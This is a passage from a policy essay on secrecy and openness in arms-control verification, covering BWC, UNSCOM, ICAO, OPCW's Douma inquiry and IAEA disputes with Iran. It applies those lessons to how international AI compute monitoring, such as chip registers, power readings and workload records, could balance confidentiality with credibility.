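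Shortly before the rejection, Rosenberg, a scientist who supported the draft, wrote in *Allergic Reaction* that the argument about trade secrets was an excuse. Rosenberg pointed out that the draft protected companies better than the chemical treaty, which the United States had already joined. The draft let the host country control access, exempted most pharmaceutical plants from declaration and barred inspectors from taking samples on ordinary visits. Other countries had held twelve trial visits and concluded each time that inspectors could protect confidential information. European drug companies, some of which belonged to the same multinationals as the American ones, had worked with their governments on policies that supported the draft.

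Mahley had been much less worried in September 2000. According to Rosenberg, he told Congress that experience with chemical inspections showed confidential information could be protected, and he was confident that negotiators could achieve the same in biology. Little about bacterial strains changed in the following ten months, so his shift may have had more to do with the change of president.

Ward (2004) argues in *The BWC Protocol* that the talks would have failed whatever the United States did. Russia wanted definitions and permitted quantities of biological agents, which Ward believed would shelter its illegal work. Iran, China and others wanted to weaken export controls, and many developing countries wanted legally binding promises of aid. The talks required consensus, so any of these governments could block an agreement. Several of them attacked the compromise text in April and May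 2001, before the United States rejected it.

Other accounts partly agree with Ward, who had been deputy head of the American delegation and had good reason to spread the blame. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Modest Progress* describes hard-line members of the bloc of developing countries as no keener on a protocol than the United States seemed to be. NTI, an American security organisation, reports that other participants considered the draft flawed but a reasonable balance between inspections and secrecy. Some wanted to approve it without the United States, but the chairman decided this made no sense given the size of the American biotechnology industry.

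Trade secrets therefore seem to have contributed to the failure, but not to have been its main cause. Even if every company had dropped its objections, the American government would still have doubted that cheats could be caught and worried about exposing its biodefence research. The worry about research had a basis, since six weeks after the rejection the *New York Times* revealed several secret American biodefence projects that an inspector might have asked about.

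Secrecy probably did more damage indirectly, by weakening the draft. According to Rosenberg, the United States insisted on excluding many sites, banning sampling on ordinary visits and giving the host control of access, and then complained that the draft was too weak. Confidentiality protections can make a government more willing to sign, but they can also weaken an agreement so much that the government no longer has a reason to sign it.

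One advantage of an AI agreement over the biological draft is that inspectors would have fewer sites to check. Almost any serious biology laboratory could make a weapon, whereas training a leading model still takes a large data centre. Inspectors could visit all of the few hundred sites, as they can with the most important chemical plants. If smaller groups of chips could train dangerous models, the number of sites would grow and the problem would become more like the biological one.

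### When inspectors spied on Iraq

The clearest failure of confidentiality happened in Iraq. In 1991, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. UNSCOM depended on governments for equipment, intelligence and the loan of most of its experts.

Coe and Vaynman's account, described earlier, explains why Saddam Hussein feared these visits. In early 1999 American newspapers confirmed much of what Iraq had alleged. They reported that the United States had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications, and that American intelligence had hidden its own equipment in the commission's monitoring system without telling the UN.

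By then the inspections had stopped. Iraq ended its cooperation in the autumn of 1998, and the inspectors left in December, hours before American and British forces began bombing. A year later the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, which employed its own inspectors instead of borrowing them from governments. Its head, Hans Blix, insisted that governments could give intelligence to the inspectors but should get none in return. Inspections did not restart until November 2002.

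The newspaper reports can't have caused Iraq to stop cooperating, because it had stopped several months earlier. Iraq's own suspicions might have, but it also wanted an end to sanctions and had obstructed inspectors from the start, when it still had weapons to hide. The spying gave Iraq a good argument for refusing and reduced support for the commission among governments that might have pressed Iraq to comply.

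Iraq also shows very little about what makes governments join, because the Security Council imposed the inspections on it after a war. Membership of the Chemical Weapons Convention kept growing in the years after the scandal, so the scandal may not have frightened governments away from inspections in general. Governments may have concluded that UNSCOM's problem was its dependence on American intelligence and that the OPCW was different.

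An AI body probably could not avoid that dependence completely. UNSCOM mixed verification with intelligence, and Acton's *International Verification and Intelligence* (2014) argues that sharing intelligence creates risks for both sides but is critical to effective verification. Blix's rule that information flows only towards the inspectors reduces one of those risks. It does not stop an inspector from secretly working for a government, which is presumably why UNMOVIC also changed who employed its staff.

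### When aviation audits became public

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets standards for air travel, published results that it had once kept confidential. Its experience is the best available test of whether governments leave when a body does this.

ICAO audits how well governments supervise their airlines, airports and pilots. When the audits started in 1996, they were voluntary and the results were confidential. In 1999 ICAO made them compulsory and began sending summaries to all member governments. In 2006 the heads of the world's aviation authorities agreed to go further, and ICAO asked each government to let it publish the results. It said that from March 2008 its website would name any government that had refused.

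No country left ICAO over the change. ICAO had 189 members in 2006 and now has 193. Publication did not stop the audits either, although some governments took longer than others to consent.

However, leaving ICAO would have done a country serious harm, because it would have struggled to persuade other countries to let its airlines land. Secrecy had also become less valuable by 2006. The United States had been publishing its own ratings of foreign aviation authorities since the 1990s, and the European Union had just started publishing a list of banned airlines. A government with poor safety supervision could expect the world to find out even if ICAO said nothing.

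The type of information matters as well. A safety audit might show that a country has too few trained inspectors, which would embarrass its government but give a rival air force little help. ICAO keeps the detailed reports from its airport security audits confidential, because a terrorist could use a list of an airport's weak points. The same governments belong to both programmes, so they evidently didn't regard publishing safety audits as a reason to publish security audits.

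ICAO's experience supports limiting secrecy to information that an adversary could use. An AI body could probably publish whether a country had submitted its chip register on time, or whether its regulator had enough staff, without driving many governments away. ICAO's experience is much weaker evidence about workload records, and no evidence about governments that would lose little by leaving.

ICAO also moved gradually, giving governments ten years to get used to the audits before they agreed to publication. An AI agreement could start by sharing results among its members and set a date for reviewing whether to publish them. Some governments might refuse to sign if they expected later publication, but a clause requiring each country's consent would help, as it seems to have done in aviation.

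### Secret testing and public reports for AI firms

The United States now has two approaches to AI developers, one of which reveals more than the other. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the federal government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. In early November *The Information* reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

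Confidential access may well appeal to developers, because a government tester can look for dangerous abilities without competitors learning how the model works. But government pressure also gave firms a reason to cooperate. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of another model at the government's request. An October analysis in the legal publication Lawfare described the result as a licensing system in practice, even though the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

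A firm that cooperates under these conditions might be responding to the promise of secrecy, the threat of losing sales or both. The government hasn't disclosed which firms take part, what they provide or whether any have refused, so outsiders can't tell how much the secrecy contributes.

California has required disclosure since January 2026, when its law SB 53 took effect. Large developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must release some information about each new leading model. They may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and these reports are exempt from its public records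 law.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law as an attempt to produce evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy. The law relies on firms to design and disclose their own safety practices, while government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

Leading developers have kept operating in California, but this is only modest evidence that publication doesn't drive firms away, because several have their headquarters in the state and all want its customers. They also write their own frameworks and choose what to redact, so they can comply without revealing much that a competitor would value. The law doesn't require them to publish model weights, training code or detailed workload records, and they would probably fight much harder against one that did.

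The redaction rule could still be useful in an international agreement. A developer that blacks out a paragraph has to acknowledge the omission and give a reason, and an official can later ask for the original. Under a fully confidential system, outsiders may not know that the paragraph exists. The rule would work better if someone independent regularly checked whether the redactions were justified, because a firm might otherwise call any embarrassing passage a trade secret.

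### What the great powers have kept for themselves

The behaviour of firms under SB 53 is a poor guide to what the United States or China would accept in a treaty, because California can fine a company that refuses to publish, but nobody can fine either government for refusing to join.

Their behaviour in earlier treaties is more informative. The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has a long confidentiality annex, but Congress then passed a law allowing the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. The Senate also required that chemical samples taken in the United States stay there for analysis. When the United States later accepted broader IAEA inspections, it reserved the right to exclude activities of direct importance to its national security. The five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, including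 China and Russia, decide for themselves which civilian nuclear sites to offer to the agency for inspection.

Confidentiality may have helped make these arrangements acceptable, but the United States evidently did not consider it enough for its most sensitive sites and wanted to be able to keep inspectors out of them. This exemption did limited harm to the nuclear system, because the agency's main task was to stop other countries from getting the bomb and nobody expected it to disarm the five that already had it. An AI agreement, however, would have to restrain the leading powers. If each could exempt its military data centres, a government could break the limit by moving the training run to one of them.

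## When inspectors' findings are disputed

A country that joins an agreement and admits inspectors can still reject their findings. Supporters of openness tend to blame secrecy, because people who cannot check a finding have little reason to believe it. But governments may reject findings that hurt them no matter how much evidence they see.

If governments dispute findings because the evidence is secret, their objections should concentrate on the missing material and fade once inspectors release it. If they dispute findings that go against their interests, they will probably object early, sometimes before there is any evidence to examine, and switch to a new objection when someone answers the old one. The OPCW's investigation of a chemical attack in Syria and the IAEA's long dispute with Iran allow a rough test of these predictions.

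### The attack on Douma

In April 2018, Douma was the last rebel-held town in a besieged area just outside Damascus. On the evening of 7 April, during a government offensive, people there reported a gas attack. Dozens of people were dead. A yellow gas cylinder lay on the roof of one apartment building, and another lay on a bed in a second building.

On 9 April Russia, Syria's ally, announced that its representatives had found no evidence of chemical weapons in Douma. On 14 April the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian government sites in response to the attack. OPCW inspectors did not reach the buildings until 21 April (OPCW, 2023). Both sides had therefore taken positions before the inspectors had any samples from the buildings to publish or withhold.

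Something similar may have happened a year earlier. Edmond Mulet, who led a joint UN and OPCW inquiry into another Syrian attack, told the *New York Times* that before he published his findings, Russian diplomats had warned him that Moscow was ready to reject them because it did not accept his methods. Russia's foreign ministry disputed Mulet's account, according to Sputnik (2017), a Russian state news agency.

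The OPCW (2018) issued an interim report on Douma that July. Its fact-finding mission finished its work on 1 March 2019 and found "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine gas, as a weapon. The mission had no mandate to say who was responsible. But Arms Control Today's *OPCW Says Chlorine Used in Syria Attack* pointed out that independent analysts thought several details of the scene were consistent with an air attack, and that only the government's side had aircraft.

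### The leaked assessment

In May 2019, a group of academics who doubted the official account published an internal OPCW document by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector. They had received it by post, according to *Denying the Obvious*, on the journalist Brian Whitaker's blog Al-Bab. Henderson argued that there was a "higher probability" that someone had placed both cylinders by hand than that they had fallen from an aircraft. If he was right, the rebels had probably staged the scene, since they controlled the town.

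The OPCW's director-general, Fernando Arias, commented only after what Al-Bab's *OPCW chief speaks about the Douma leaked document* (2019) calls a lengthy silence. Arias said he had authorised an investigation into the leak and stood by the mission's "impartial and professional conclusions", SABC News reported. The OPCW said it left out the assessment because the mission had no mandate to consider who had put the cylinders there. Its critics called this an excuse in *How the OPCW's investigation of the Douma incident was nobbled*. They had a point, because the official report had cited ballistics studies implying that the cylinders fell from the air, and the OPCW could not easily publish evidence for one explanation while claiming that the other was outside its remit.

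That October a second dissenter, known as Alex, gave his account to a private panel in Brussels appointed by the Courage Foundation, which supports whistleblowers. The panel's members said they were convinced, according to Al-Bab's *Whistleblower versus watchdog* (2019). Outsiders could not check Alex's claims until WikiLeaks posted an email in late November and five more documents in mid-December. By then his supporters on social media were treating the claims as fact, as Al-Bab's *Leaked OPCW documents* describes. Secrecy had made both the OPCW's account and Alex's hard to test.

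### The inquiry into the leaks

Outside investigators interviewed 29 people for the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) and found that two former inspectors, whom they called A and B, had committed serious breaches. Both inspectors had refused to cooperate.

Inspector A wrote the leaked assessment. According to the inquiry, he had helped take measurements at one of the buildings but did not belong to the fact-finding mission. He had not seen all of its witness interviews and laboratory results, or the studies it commissioned from three independent experts. He gave university professors a USB drive containing files from the OPCW's most secret category, after telling them that the organisation had officially engaged them. He also showed his assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it. The investigators could not establish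 who had sent the assessment to the academics.

Inspector B worked on the interim report, raised concerns about it, and then agreed to it in writing. He left in August 2018, and the mission did most of its analysis in the following seven months.

These are reasons to be cautious about the dissenters, but they don't show that the dissenters were wrong. An engineer who has seen only part of the evidence can still be right about whether a cylinder fits through a hole. *OPCW Tries to Discredit Whistleblowers in Response to Douma Leaks* (2020) argued that the inquiry had ignored the substance of the leaks. That is true of the six pages the OPCW published, which deal with who broke the rules and contain almost nothing about the physics.

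### The answer of 2023

In June 2018 OPCW members voted to create a separate team that could name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The team published its conclusions on Douma on 27 January 2023. It found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the two cylinders, and that chlorine from one of them had killed 43 people, whom the team identified by name. It reviewed 66 witness statements and data on 70 samples, and consulted ten experts.

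The report includes a detailed reply to Henderson. At the first building, the cylinder had made a hole in the roof without falling through it. Henderson assumed in his simulations that an aircraft would have dropped it from at least 500 metres, and from that height it should have gone through. He concluded that someone had probably placed the cylinder over an existing crater. The team's experts answered that he had not justified the 500-metre minimum. His results ruled out a high drop, but a lower one could still explain the damage.

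The basic physics is simple. If we ignore air resistance, an object dropped from height *h* lands at a speed of √(2 × 9.8 × *h*):

From 500 metres: √(2 × 9.8 × 500) ≈ 99 metres per second

From 175 metres: √(2 × 9.8 × 175) ≈ 59 metres per second

The team's experts found that a drop from as low as 175 metres could have caused the damage. Impact energy is proportional to height, so the impact on the roof from the 500-metre drop would have had nearly three times as much energy.

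At the second building, Henderson could not find a way for the cylinder to have passed through the hole in the roof with its valve intact. The team estimated that the cylinder and the metal frame around it were 167.5 centimetres long, while the hole measured 166 centimetres. But the impact had bent the fins and torn the end of the frame, which shortened the assembly to about 150 centimetres.

The team also considered whether someone could have faked the chemical traces with household bleach. It concluded that only chlorine gas at high concentration would explain the chemicals in the samples and where they were found. The head of the team, Oñate (2023), added in *Briefing to the Members of the United Nations Security Council* that anyone staging the attack would have had to reproduce the way gas spreads through two buildings, without knowing where inspectors would take samples.

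Any engineer can check the argument about the roof without trusting the OPCW, which is the main benefit of publishing it. But the reply came three years and eight months after the leak. Most of it used photographs, measurements and calculations that put no witness at risk, so the OPCW could probably have published something similar in 2019.

### What Russia and Syria still disputed

Some objections concerned material that the OPCW really had withheld. An unnamed third party collected one of the 70 samples, a piece of concrete, the day after the attack, and it did not reach an OPCW-approved laboratory until late July. The team was satisfied that it had traced the sample's movements in between, but Russia's ambassador complained that nobody had told members who the third party was. The public report also relies on unnamed witnesses and aircraft spotters.

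The OPCW had good reason to hide some of these names, because it had reliable information that people with knowledge of the attack had faced threats. The unnamed collector also matters less than Russia suggested, since the inspectors had gathered most of the other samples themselves. Russia could also read more than the public, because the OPCW made the redacted paragraphs available to all its members. But some redactions protected very little. In one paragraph of the public version, the OPCW blacked out a Syrian general's name twice and then printed his surname in the next sentence.

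Publication only partly answered an objection about the helicopters. Russia argued that Syrian helicopters stayed above 2,000 metres over towns to avoid being shot down, whereas the damage at the second building implied a drop from below 1,000. The team replied that the attack took place after sunset, when a low-flying helicopter was harder to see, and that pilots it consulted thought a low flight was plausible. Flight records might settle the dispute, but Syria and Russia did not provide any.

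Other objections concerned legal authority, not missing evidence. Russia held that OPCW members had exceeded their powers when they created the attribution team, so it had no duty to cooperate with the team. Its foreign minister had once claimed to have "irrefutable evidence" that the attack was staged. When the OPCW asked Russia for relevant information in January 2022, Russia repeated its legal objection and supplied no evidence.

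Syria ignored the team's requests and refused to let it visit the buildings. In July 2021 Syria reported that the two cylinders it had been storing since 2018 had been destroyed, so the team could not examine them. When the findings came out, Syria's foreign ministry said it "totally rejects" them, according to Rudaw. Xinhua's *Syria dismisses report on alleged 2018 chemical attack* (2023) adds that the ministry accused the United States of politicising and fabricating such reports.

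The foreign ministers of the United States, Britain, France and Germany, on the other side, were just as quick to endorse the findings. They did so within a day, in the *Joint Statement on OPCW Report Finding Syrian Regime Responsible* by Blinken, Cleverly and colleagues (2023). The report is 139 pages long, and probably none of these governments changed its mind after reading it.

### Syria after Assad

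Syria's attitude to the OPCW changed completely after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The new government worked with the organisation to identify weapons material from the Assad era, as Massoud (2026) reports in *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era*. By September 2026 the OPCW had resumed inspections and confirmed that Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

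In July the OPCW's Executive Council restored the voting rights that Syria lost in 2021. The Council decided by consensus, according to *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support* (Eyon, 2026), an article from Syria's state news agency. In November the OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, praised Syria's cooperation, according to the same agency's *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026).

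The discovery of the bombs suggests the OPCW was right to doubt Assad's claim to have given up his chemical weapons. It does not show who attacked Douma, and the new government does not seem to have released any records about that attack. Flight logs or orders from Dumayr, the airbase the attribution team identified, could be valuable if they survive.

Assad's government rejected the OPCW's work, while the government that replaced his welcomed its inspectors, without any obvious change in the OPCW's secrecy rules. This is fairly strong evidence that Syria's position depended more on its government's interests than on the OPCW's secrecy. The new government's interests are also a reason not to treat it as a neutral witness, because its leaders fought against Assad and benefit from findings that blame him.

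### How the IAEA judges a country

Russia's complaint about the IAEA started with a secret method. The agency accepted intelligence from member governments after 1991, and it also began to assess each country as a whole and tailor its inspections to it, instead of applying the same checks everywhere.

*Intel Inside* (Hibbs, 2012) reports that the agency's specialists did not explain these changes well. They produced a series of labels, such as "information-driven safeguards" and the "State-Level Concept", while many member governments understood little of what was happening. The agency told members that each country would have its own inspection regime and could not negotiate it. In September 2012 members asked the director-general, Yukiya Amano, for an explanation.

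Russian diplomats called the new approach "intelligence-driven". They worried that the United States or its allies could supply bad information about a country friendly to Russia and then use the agency's conclusions as cover for interfering there. Hibbs lists specific Russian grievances, including the agency's handling of information about a former Soviet weapons scientist who had worked in Iran. Iran, claiming to speak for more than a hundred non-aligned countries, took up the same argument and said the West wanted to use inspections to get at weaker states' military secrets.

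Russia and Iran had political reasons to object, but the membership as a whole asked for an explanation, and the request was reasonable. If nobody knows how the agency decides which countries need closer inspection, a government that gets more visits than its neighbour can't tell whether the agency has found something suspicious or is biased.

The agency gave its board a long written account of its method in 2013 and another in 2014. Such an account can show members which factors count and who weighs them without exposing any spy, but it can't show whether a particular piece of intelligence is genuine. A fair procedure can still produce a wrong answer if a government supplies a forgery, so the part of Russia's complaint about bad intelligence would remain even if members understood the method perfectly.

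### Evidence that Iran could not examine

Iran's dispute with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was partly about evidence that Iran had not been allowed to study. In the 2000s, governments gave the agency documents that described Iranian work on explosives and a missile warhead. Iran called the documents forgeries. In 2008, the agency reported that it had received much of the material only in electronic form and did not have permission to give Iran copies.

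Iran had a fair complaint, whatever it had been doing, because it could not show that a date was wrong or a signature was fake without examining the documents. The agency may not have had the best version of them either. Hibbs explains that governments often degrade evidence before handing it over to protect their sources, which makes it harder to authenticate.

A leak made matters worse in late 2012, when the Associated Press published a graph of nuclear weapon yields that supposedly came from Iran. Officials from a country critical of Iran's nuclear programme had supplied it to strengthen the case against Iran. Hibbs thought the agency had probably already evaluated the graph and discussed whether it was genuine, but Amano would neither confirm nor deny having seen it. This was probably the worst combination of secrecy and disclosure, since the public could see the evidence but not the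 agency's opinion of it.

In 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, correctly concluded that intelligence about renewed nuclear work in Iraq was not genuine. In 2011 his successor, Yukiya Amano, judged the intelligence on Iran to be authentic and published his findings. People who remembered that the agency had rejected the Iraq intelligence had some reason to trust its judgment on Iran, even without seeing the documents.

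Better access to originals might not have changed Iran's position. In 2018 Israel displayed a large archive that its agents had taken from a warehouse in Tehran, and let some foreign experts study parts of it. Iran, which had earlier objected that it had not seen the originals, now dismissed the archive as a fabrication, as one would expect if its interests drove its objections. But Israel is Iran's enemy and chose what to show, so this was a poor test of what a neutral release would have achieved.

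### Inspections in Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board voted that Iran had breached its obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later joined in bombing Iranian nuclear sites. In July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iranian officials also accused the agency of leaking secrets to Israel, including the names of nuclear scientists, a charge outsiders can hardly check. Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo that September on how to resume inspections, but Iran abandoned the deal within months.

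The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. By November, inspectors had still not returned to any of the sites bombed in 2025. In the most recent quarter they had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026).

Before the war Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. Rafael Grossi, the head of the UN nuclear agency, has said this could be enough for up to ten bombs. Inspectors should normally verify such material every month, so they have missed about 17 checks. They also don't know the exact location of a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan, which they were due to visit on the day the first strikes began, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

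Each side blames the other. Grossi told the UN Security Council in October that access was "Iran's legal obligation" (*UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, Al-Monitor, 2026). Iran had already called it "irrational" to expect normal inspections during continuing attacks, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV (*Routine nuclear inspections 'impossible' amid aggression*, 2026). In November, Iran's ambassador said that holding the country responsible would be blaming the victim (*Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, Press TV, 2026).

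Iran is now asking for more confidentiality in this dispute. The United States recently offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme, and Iran wrote to the agency to stress that nobody must disclose or exploit what the agency knows. Iran presumably fears that the reward will tempt someone with access to the agency's records. The agency reported Iran's concern to member governments on 13 November in a confidential report, which the Associated Press had seen by that morning.

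The agency protects inspection records more carefully than its quarterly reports. But if Iran has hidden its uranium from American and Israeli bombers, it has a reason not to let inspectors find it. Iran might also be hiding the uranium so that it can build a bomb later. Either motive would lead it to keep inspectors out, and publishing more data would not reassure it. A credible promise to stop the attacks would reveal more about Iran's motive, because a country that only wanted safety would then have less reason to refuse inspections.

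### Why inspectors still need intelligence

Acton argues that inspectors should still accept intelligence after such disputes, because spies and inspectors have complementary strengths. A national intelligence agency is more flexible and better at finding the first signs of a secret site, but other countries may not believe what it says. An international body has the legitimacy to go to the site and confirm or disprove the allegation, but without tips it may never know where to look. Acton thinks governments should share intelligence more often and take steps to make the practice less controversial.

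Western intelligence services discovered Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow while Iran was building it in secret. Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency about the plant in September 2009, shortly before the United States, Britain and France exposed it, and inspectors visited the following month. Iran's admission and the inspectors' visit confirmed that the plant existed, so nobody needed to see the original intelligence to know that.

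A document about past research is harder to replace in this way, because there may be nothing left to visit. An AI inspectorate would face both kinds of case. Inspectors could check a tip about an undeclared data centre by going there and counting the chips. They might be unable to check a tip that a declared centre had trained a forbidden model six months earlier, if the operator had since erased its records.

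One sensible rule would be to let secret intelligence trigger an inspection but not support a finding by itself. Before accusing a country, the verification body would need evidence that the country could see and answer. Some real violations would go unproven under this rule, and governments would have to decide whether to accept that in exchange for findings that were harder to dismiss.

### What openness can cure

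The disputes suggest four causes of rejection, and openness is much better at curing some than others.

| Cause | Example | Can openness cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden evidence | Documents that Iran could not copy | Partly, if the source can safely release them |
| Hidden method | The IAEA's way of assessing countries | Mostly |
| Leaks | The yield graph given to the press | Rarely |
| Plain interest | Russia's denial before inspectors reached the buildings in Douma | No |

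Secrecy about methods should usually be the easiest kind to fix. The OPCW could explain how fast a cylinder falls without identifying a witness, and the IAEA could explain how it assesses countries without naming its informants. An AI verification body could likewise publish its assumptions about chip utilisation while keeping secret the exact signs that lead it to investigate a site.

Leaks mostly call for better security and for staff who do not secretly work for a government, as some UNSCOM staff did in Iraq. Openness helps only when the leaked material was safe to publish. Henderson's assessment did so much damage partly because the OPCW had left it out of the official report. If the OPCW had published his calculations with a reply in March 2019, the leak would have revealed nothing new.

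Self-interest seems to explain most of what Russia and Assad's government did over Douma. They rejected the allegation before there was a finding, withheld records that might have cleared Syria, and kept their position after the OPCW answered some of their arguments. Iran's behaviour is harder to classify. It had a real grievance about hidden evidence and, since 2025, a real fear of attack, but it has also had strong reasons to hide things.

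Openness can still influence governments with less at stake. In April 2021, OPCW members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's rights over earlier attacks, with 34 abstentions, a quarter of the total. In June 2025, the IAEA board voted 19 to 3 for a resolution on Iran, with 11 abstentions, a third of the total. Some of the abstaining governments were probably protecting their trade or alliances, but others may have been unsure whom to believe. The independent seismologists who examined the suspected nuclear tests of 1997 and 2020 were useful to governments that were unsure.

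An AI verification body will also have analysts who dissent from its findings. In the case of the data centre with the flat power load, one analyst might assume 40% utilisation and another 50%. If the body published only the first figure and the second leaked, it would appear to have covered up the disagreement. Publishing both figures, with the reasons for choosing one, would weaken the finding a little but make a leak less likely to discredit it. It would reveal nothing about the operator's code.

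## How much AI monitoring data would reveal

An operator could publish its average chip utilisation and lose very little, but publishing its training code and finished model could cost the company most of its value. People debating whether monitoring data should be open often overlook this difference.

The table lists the main kinds of data. Nobody has measured the harm from releasing each kind, so the last column is a judgement.

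| Item | What a rival could learn | What an outsider could check | Already public? | Cost of publishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site location | Where to spy or attack | Whether a country has declared its large sites | Many large sites | Low, except for secret military sites |
| Chip count | How much computing power a country has | Whether a site could break the limit | Rough estimates for many large sites | Low for rounded figures, disputed for exact ones |
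| Power draw | How busy a site is, and when | Whether the declared use is plausible | Capacity often, actual use rarely | Low for yearly totals, disputed for detailed readings |
| Network traffic | How chips work together, and possibly what they send | Whether chips could be training one large model | No | Disputed for volumes, high for contents |
| Workload records | What a laboratory is working on, and how | Whether a declared run happened as described | No | High, except for brief summaries |
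| Training declarations | Which models are coming, and roughly when | Whether a developer gave notice | Sometimes | Disputed before a model's release, low afterwards |
| Code and model weights | How to build or run the model | Almost anything about the model | Only if the developer releases them | Very high |
| Safety test results | What a model can and can't do | Whether it has passed an agreed danger level | Some scores | Low for scores, high for test questions |

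### What each check needs to see

A verification body's methods determine how much of this data it has to collect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines the options, assuming that the cheater is a government willing to spend billions of dollars. Scher also co-wrote the draft treaty described earlier.

They found that giving inspectors more access can often replace developing new technology. Inspectors could read the code running on the chips with existing technology, whereas many methods that reveal less need years of development.

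| Check | What inspectors need to see | Time to develop (2024 estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips in person | The chips and their identifiers | Under 1 year |
| Locating chips by how fast they answer a signal | Each chip's rough location | 2–4 years |
| Limiting the connections between groups of chips | Network equipment and camera footage, but no code | Under 1 year |
| Recognising approved work by its power and network pattern | The code at first, then only sensor readings | Under 2 years |
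| Re-running parts of a training run | Training data, settings and saved copies of the model | 1–5 years |
| Confirming that the tested model is the one in use | Digital fingerprints of its code and weights | 1–4 years |

Limiting the connections between chips requires unusually little information. Chips in a large training run must constantly exchange huge amounts of data about what the model has learned, while chips that answer written requests mostly send out text. Inspectors could cap the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips and use cameras to check that nobody changes the wiring.

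The operator of the data centre with the flat power load could have accepted such a cap on the 16,000 chips it said were processing archives. Inspectors would then have needed training records only for the other 4,000. The cap might also block some of the operator's permitted work with images or video, and better methods of training across distant chips could eventually make it useless.

Scher and Thiergart also recommend building AI data centres away from other computers and sensitive military sites, so that inspectors see less that is unrelated to the agreement.

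Proposals for international AI agreements include less sensitive records more often than the most sensitive ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals. Seven include a register of chip locations, but only three would have inspectors re-run declared work.

### What satellites and paperwork already show

Large data centres are hard to hide. The research group Epoch AI tracks them through satellite pictures, building permits and company statements. According to its *Methodology*, analysts look for outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation.

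The first release of Epoch AI's data center hub covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing power, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated the hub's coverage at 46%, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%.

The method works in China too. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has as much computing power as 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It concludes that one building was operating, based partly on blurred cooling fans in satellite pictures and cars parked outside. A local government notice helped date the completion of another.

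The site has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A government that has fallen behind might want to hide a gap like this, but anyone can already look it up.

Companies also disclose a good deal to investors. In a share prospectus quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), SpaceX disclosed that it was training its Grok 5 model at Colossus 2. It also disclosed that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity there and at a sister site. According to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in its own prospectus that it might pay as much as $567 billion for computing capacity and intended to open its own sites.

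Outsiders can also estimate how many chips a site holds. Suppose each chip at the invented data centre uses 700 watts. Epoch AI's standard allowances are a factor of 1.74 for the rest of the computing equipment and 1.2 for cooling and other losses at a large operator. The site's 28 megawatts would then imply

28,000,000 ÷ 1.2 ÷ (700 × 1.74) ≈ 19,200 chips

That is close to the declared 20,000. Someone with only satellite pictures would also have to estimate the power. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, which here gives a range of roughly 14,000 to 27,000 chips. Even 14,000 chips at 40% utilisation could perform 2.9 × 10²⁵ operations in 60 days. A rough count is therefore enough to show that the site could break the limit, though even an exact count wouldn't show whether it had.

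Koopmanschap and Barten write that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The draft treaty would make countries declare any group of more than 16 H100s. A public register would therefore add most to outsiders' knowledge of small sites, whose entries they would be least able to check.

It is also easier to find out who owns chips than where they are. In the older Epoch AI figures that Koopmanschap and Barten used, analysts had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million leading AI chips to a company but had found the sites of only 15%. Even when analysts find a site, they often can't tell who is using it, because rental deals may be secret.

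A verification body could use public sources to check what governments declare. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one of several independent checks. If the body published the locations and rounded chip counts of large commercial sites, outsiders could more easily look for omissions, and rivals would learn little they couldn't already find out.

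### Power readings and network traffic

Outsiders can estimate how much power a site could use, but its actual consumption is usually private. In Europe, companies and campaigners are already arguing over whether to publish consumption figures.

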